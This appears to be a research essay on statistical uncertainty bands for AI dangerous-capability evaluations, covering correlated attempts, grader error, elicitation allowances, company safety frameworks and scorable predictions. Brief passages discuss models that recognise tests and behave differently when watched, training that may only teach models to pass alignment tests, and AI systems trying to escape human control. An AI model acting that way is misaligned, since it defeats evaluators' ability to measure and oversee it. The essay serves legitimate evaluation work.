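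Miller's formula works well when there are many groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that with few groups its intervals had the wrong coverage, and only a Bayesian model that included the grouping did well. Miller's formula also fails completely after zero successes, because every score equals the average and all the products in the formula are zero.

A simpler correction is to work out how many independent attempts would provide as much information. With *m* attempts per task and a correlation *ρ* between attempts at the same task, the effective sample is

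*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With *ρ* = 0.5, the 60 attempts are equivalent to 60/3.5, or about 17, independent ones. Seventeen failures in a row are much less surprising than 60, so the upper bound rises from 4.9% to 16%.

The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and the 60 failures can't support it, because a model that fails every attempt produces the same results whether its attempts are closely linked or independent. An evaluator has to estimate *ρ* from other models, or from easier tasks that the model sometimes solves. In METR's results, a model's attempts at a given task usually all passed or all failed, which suggests that *ρ* can be high.

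The bound also depends on how the correlation is modeled. The effective-sample method is an approximation based on how much an average varies. Bowyer and colleagues instead use a grouped model, which gives each task its own success rate drawn from a Beta distribution. With the correlation fixed at 0.5, their model puts the bound at about 12%. The effective-sample method is therefore more cautious in this example, but the four-point difference comes only from the choice of formula.

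More attempts at the same ten tasks would barely lower the bound. The effective sample size can't exceed 20, the number of tasks divided by *ρ*, so the bound would stay above 13% even after thousands of attempts. Miller makes a similar calculation for tests whose questions range evenly from very easy to very hard. Answering each question twice reduces the variance of the average by a third, and answering it four times reduces it by half, but no number of repeats reduces it by more than two-thirds.

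The corrected bound covers other tasks of the same kind, but it assumes that the ten tasks were drawn at random from a large supply. Evaluators usually choose tasks that already exist, fit their budget and can be graded by a program. No formula can show whether success on such tasks means success in a real attack, so this part of the second layer depends on judgment.

### Errors in grading and setup

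Sampling formulas also assume that the grades are correct. Many evaluators use an AI model as the grader and often defend this by showing that it usually agrees with people. Arawjo found that high agreement is a poor defense because, for many common measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when the AI and human grades agreed almost perfectly.

Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a small sample of human grades to correct an AI grader's results. If an AI grader finds misbehavior in 10% of 1,000 runs, the usual 95% interval is about 8% to 12%. Suppose people and the AI grader both grade another 100 runs. The AI grader flags nine and the people flag 13, because the AI grader missed five cases and wrongly flagged one. Adding the four-point difference gives a corrected rate of 14%, which is outside the original interval. The new interval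 is wider, at roughly 9% to 19%, because the correction comes from only 100 runs. Arawjo advises against the method when there are fewer than 15 human grades or when the AI grader's scores have little relation to people's.

The computers that run a test can also change its result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that differences in setup alone can change scores on programming tests by more than the few points that often separate the leading models. Repeating the test on the same computers would not reveal this error. An evaluator can measure it by running part of the test in two or three configurations, and then add the difference to the uncertainty band.

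### An allowance for weak elicitation

The next layer covers what the model could do with better tools, prompts or training. Past re-tests are the most direct evidence, but they report gains in different ways, and adding a fixed number of points can push a high score above 100%. Applying the gain to the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), keeps the score below 100%. A success rate of 50% means odds of 1, and 75% means odds of 3.

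Tripling the odds turns the 16% bound into about 36%:

0.16/0.84 ≈ 0.19, then 3 × 0.19 ≈ 0.57, and 0.57/1.57 ≈ 0.36

The factor of three is also an assumption. The right factor depends on what the new test still lacks, and the re-tests described earlier show how uncertain it is. METR's extra work on prompts and tools multiplied GPT-4's odds of success by 1.4, while Naptime's tools multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's odds of success on buffer overflow tests by 47.

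Multiplying the odds assumes that better elicitation strengthens an ability the model already has. If the true success rate is exactly zero without a certain tool and 50% with it, no multiplier describes the gain.

A second source of evidence is a curve of the model's performance against its computing budget. The evaluator runs the test at several budgets and extends the trend to the budget a real attacker could use. For example, if a model succeeds in 5% of attempts with one million tokens and 10% with ten million, the tenfold increase has roughly doubled its odds of success. If the trend continues, the model will succeed in about 19% of attempts with 100 million tokens. A score that is still rising at the largest budget is a clear sign that the test has not reached the model's limit. A flat curve is weaker evidence that it has, because the model may lack a necessary tool rather than computing.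 The method also needs some successes, so the developer in the example would have to fit the curve to easier tasks or to partial progress.

A third approach looks at what other models have achieved. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected thousands of test results for openly available models. For each test, they estimated the score that only about 2% of models exceed at a given level of computing used in initial training. The curve has the form

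*q*(*z*) = *y*₀ + *L* / (1 + *e*^−(*a* + *βz*))

where *z* is the logarithm of training compute. The score starts near *y*₀, rises with compute and levels off at *y*₀ + *L*. To place the curve near the top of the results, the fitting procedure penalizes a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it.

For models trained with 10²⁴ operations, the curve gives 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems. If an evaluator's model used that much computing and scored 30%, the evaluator would know that similar models had done much better after further training. Moving from 30% to 54% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, and that factor would be a sensible starting point for the elicitation allowance on that test.

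Zhang and colleagues checked the curves by fitting them to models from one period and applying them to models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A two-point shortfall means that 4% of models exceeded the curve, twice as many as intended. In mathematics, newer models exceeded it even more often, because training methods had improved. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new kind of training recipe could raise the curve at any level of computing.

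They also compared models only within the range of computing that the earlier models covered. The most powerful models, for which safety evaluations matter most, often lie beyond that range. The six tests measure ordinary skills such as following instructions, for which thousands of scores exist, but nobody has a comparable collection of scores for dangerous abilities.

### Why 36% is not a 95% bound

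The 95% attached to the first bound means that if the true success rate were above 4.9%, 60 independent attempts would all fail less than 5% of the time. The 16% bound carries the same guarantee if the assumed correlation is right and the approximation holds. The 36% figure has no such guarantee, because the factor of three did not come from random sampling. Nobody has shown that better elicitation multiplies the odds by three or less in any particular share of cases.

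The figure is also very sensitive to both assumptions:

| Correlation within tasks | Effective sample | No elicitation allowance | Odds tripled | Odds multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5% | 13% | 34% |
| 0.2 | 30 | 10% | 24% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 17 | 16% | 36% | 66% |
| 0.8 | 12 | 22% | 46% | 74% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% | 51% | 78% |

The same 60 failures can give an upper bound of 5% or 78%, depending on two assumptions. A developer who wanted to clear the model could choose the assumptions that give 5% without changing any data, so evaluators should set both before they see the results.

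An evaluator can restore a meaningful percentage by stating how likely each elicitation gain is. Suppose the evaluator considers no gain, a threefold gain and a tenfold gain equally likely. Combining these beliefs with the Bayesian calculation for 17 failed attempts gives an 86% chance that the true rate is below 36%. To be 95% sure, the evaluator would have to raise the bound to about 53%. These probabilities are coherent but only as good as the beliefs about the three factors, which critics can dispute directly because they are stated.

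### From the test to ordinary use

A model may behave differently in use than in a test, and this can be the largest source of uncertainty in behavioral tests. Anthropic writes that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations that somebody built.

Evaluators can sometimes bound the part of the gap that comes from a model's awareness of being tested. Awareness shaped a choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that cheema discusses, which limits how much misbehavior awareness could have hidden. If the model misbehaved in 1% of all transcripts, then in the worst case every instance came from the other 57%, where the rate would be 1%/0.57, or about 1.75%.

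When every run is clean, the equivalent step is to discard the runs in which the model recognized the test. Sixty independent clean runs would then count as 34, and the upper bound would rise from 5% to about 8%.

Both corrections assume that the reviewers identified every test the model recognized, and that the model acts in ordinary use as it does in tests it doesn't recognize. If the model had recognized 90% of the tests, the worst-case factor would be 10 instead of 1.75. The correction can also be too large, since OpenAI found that its models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work.

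Other differences are harder to bound. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to do well on alignment tests. Cotra also argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that this risk is hard to bound confidently even over a few months. The fourth layer is mostly judgment for risks of this kind.

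### Allowing for causes nobody has seen

Lowering the stated confidence represents an unknown cause of failure more clearly than widening the band, because nobody knows how far such a failure would move the result. If an estimate like Good–Turing, applied to a record of past evaluations, gives a 5% chance of failure from an unseen cause, a band with 95% coverage for the known errors has about 90% coverage overall (0.95 × 0.95). In the example, the 86% confidence in the 36% bound would fall to about 82%.

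Hardly any evaluator has such a record, so the 5% would usually be a guess. Evaluators can also rely on judgment instead of data in the earlier layers when tests stop being useful. By February 2026, models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* notes that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about what Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

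A survey of 16 people is too small to give a narrow uncertainty band, even for staff opinion. If all 16 had given the same answer, up to 17% of the whole staff could still have disagreed, by the same calculation as for 16 failed attempts. METR also objected to how Anthropic framed the questions and to its counting a missing answer as a negative one. METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

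METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. A correct conclusion can therefore rest on a weak argument, and an evaluator who reuses that argument for the next model may reach a wrong one.

### What company policies and laws require

Companies have their own versions of an uncertainty band, usually called safety buffers or margins. Most of these allow for growth in a model's capabilities between tests, rather than for the problems described above. Under Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, the company planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective training compute and aimed for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used alert thresholds, which should give a warning if a model might reach a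 critical capability before the next round of tests. Neither buffer would protect against a test that had missed a capability, unless the evaluator made the buffer larger for that purpose.

Anthropic has since moved away from fixed rules. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes version 3.0 of the policy as built on flexibility and the requirement of a "strong argument", and notes that Anthropic can change the contents at any time. This flexibility lets the company adjust its margins as it learns, but outsiders can't tell in advance how large they will be.

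Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that danger thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" with no measurable condition. An uncertainty band is of little use with such a threshold, because nobody can tell whether the band reaches it. The scores cover written commitments, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse.

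The law is beginning to refer to these policies. Under the EU's AI Act, a company can show that it meets its obligations by signing a code of practice, which requires a safety framework. The code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, calls for a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty in the risk assessment, but does not set the margin's size. Its examples of what to account for include weak elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A signatory therefore has a reason to keep a record of past errors, which most evaluators lack.

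California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises a numerical margin is easier to fine than one that promises an "appropriate" margin, so the law may discourage companies from stating bands precisely enough to be checked.

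### When the band crosses the danger threshold

In the example, the model never succeeded, and the company's threshold is 20%. The 16% bound is below the threshold, but the 36% bound is above it. The company can gather more evidence, add the safeguards or accept the risk.

More evidence helps little unless it addresses the main source of uncertainty. Unlimited further attempts at the same ten tasks would lower the 36% bound only to about 33%. If the model instead failed all six attempts at each of 22 tasks, the bound would drop to just below 20%. Better elicitation could also help, because the staff could justify a factor smaller than three if the model still failed every task when given the tools they had left out.

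If there is no time for this, the company can treat the model as dangerous without claiming that it is, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of safeguards, which it designed for models that could substantially help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had this capability, but it could not clearly rule it out, which it had done for earlier models. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" biological capability, though it said it lacked definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

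In both cases, the company applied safeguards because it could not rule out the danger, which is how a decision based on the top of an uncertainty band works. Neither company published a probability that its model was over the threshold. If later evidence showed that Opus 4 could not have helped a novice, Anthropic's decision would not be an evaluation failure, because Anthropic had not concluded that it could. Anthropic did conclude that Opus 4 did not need the next level of safeguards, and later evidence could overturn that conclusion.

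### False alarms and misses

Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *q* be the chance that the model is over the threshold, *M* the cost of releasing a dangerous model without the safeguards and *F* the cost of adding them to a harmless one. Adding the safeguards has the lower expected cost if they work and

*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Given the evaluator's beliefs about elicitation described earlier, there is about a 30% chance that the true success rate exceeds 20%. The company should add the safeguards if a miss would be more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Acting whenever the chance of danger exceeds 5% makes sense only if a miss is at least 19 times as bad. Many evaluators use 95% bounds out of habit, without asking whether this ratio suits the decision.

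For catastrophic harm, 19 may be much too low. Stelling and colleagues note that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would remove the chance to learn from accidents as other industries have. But false alarms also do harm, because unneeded safeguards delay releases, can block biologists or security researchers doing legitimate work, and use staff time that could go to a more serious danger. If a company classified every model as dangerous, the classification would no longer help anyone decide which models to examine.

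Narrow safeguards ease the conflict by making false alarms less disruptive. Anthropic's restrictions on Opus 4 targeted help with these kinds of weapons, so most users would rarely notice them. The less disruptive a safeguard is, the lower the probability of danger needed to justify it. A precaution such as halting development needs stronger evidence or a much larger possible harm.

Most false alarms hurt the developer, through lost sales and delays, whereas the public would bear most of the harm from a miss. A developer that chooses its own elicitation factor after seeing the results therefore has an incentive to choose a low one. This is a strong reason to settle the assumptions in advance or let an outside evaluator set them.

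### Publishing a band that others can score

A band becomes evidence about an evaluator's accuracy only when somebody checks it against a later result. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from an international network of government bodies that work on AI evaluation, recommends publishing enough information for people to understand, trust and responsibly use a result. To make a band scorable, the evaluator also has to state a prediction that could turn out wrong. An entry for the invented model might look like this:

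| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and model | December 5, 2026, with the exact model version |
| Prediction | An outside team will succeed in at most 36% of attempts at new tasks of the same kind |
| Confidence | 80%, after an allowance for unseen causes |
| Assumptions | Correlation of 0.5 within tasks, odds tripled for weak elicitation |
| Method version | 2.1, with a command line, six attempts per task and ten million tokens per attempt |
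| Danger threshold | 20%, as defined on that date |
| Re-test | June 2027, with 30 new tasks and 50 million tokens per attempt |

Without the method version, readers can't tell whether a run of misses came from the current method or from one the evaluator has replaced. The threshold also needs a date, because a reader who compares an old band with a new threshold could reach the wrong conclusion. Anthropic, for example, updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons before its August 2026 report.

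Setting a fixed re-test date for every model reduces the bias that makes known failures a poor sample. Evaluators who re-test only the models they have begun to doubt will miss many of the predictions that held. The re-test should be more thorough than the original, since repeating a weak test would confirm the first result without challenging it. Even then, a result of 25% would show only that this re-test did not refute the 36% prediction.

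Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, try to verify or falsify the companies' stated safety claims, and report the results publicly. An evaluator in that position could run the re-tests and would have access to the original model even after the company withdrew it from sale.

Once enough results are in, the simplest score is coverage, the share of predictions that held. About four of 20 independent predictions made with 80% confidence should fail. Eight or more failures would be strong evidence of overconfidence, because a well-calibrated evaluator would have that many only 3% of the time. But 20 predictions are too few to detect moderate overconfidence reliably. An evaluator whose predictions held only 60% of the time would still have fewer than eight failures in 42% of sets of 20.

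Coverage alone also rewards useless predictions, since an upper bound of 100% never fails. The penalty that Zhang and colleagues use to fit their curves can solve this problem too. For an 80% upper bound, the evaluator loses 0.2 points for every percentage point by which the bound is too high and 0.8 for every point by which it is too low. If the re-test finds a success rate of 25%, these are the penalties for three possible bounds:

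| Published upper bound | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 16% | 7.2 |
| 36% | 2.2 |
| 100% | 15.0 |

An evaluator gets the lowest expected penalty by stating the bound they believe has an 80% chance of holding. If the tasks and re-tests are similar, the scores can also be compared across method versions to measure directly whether a revision improved the evaluator's judgment.
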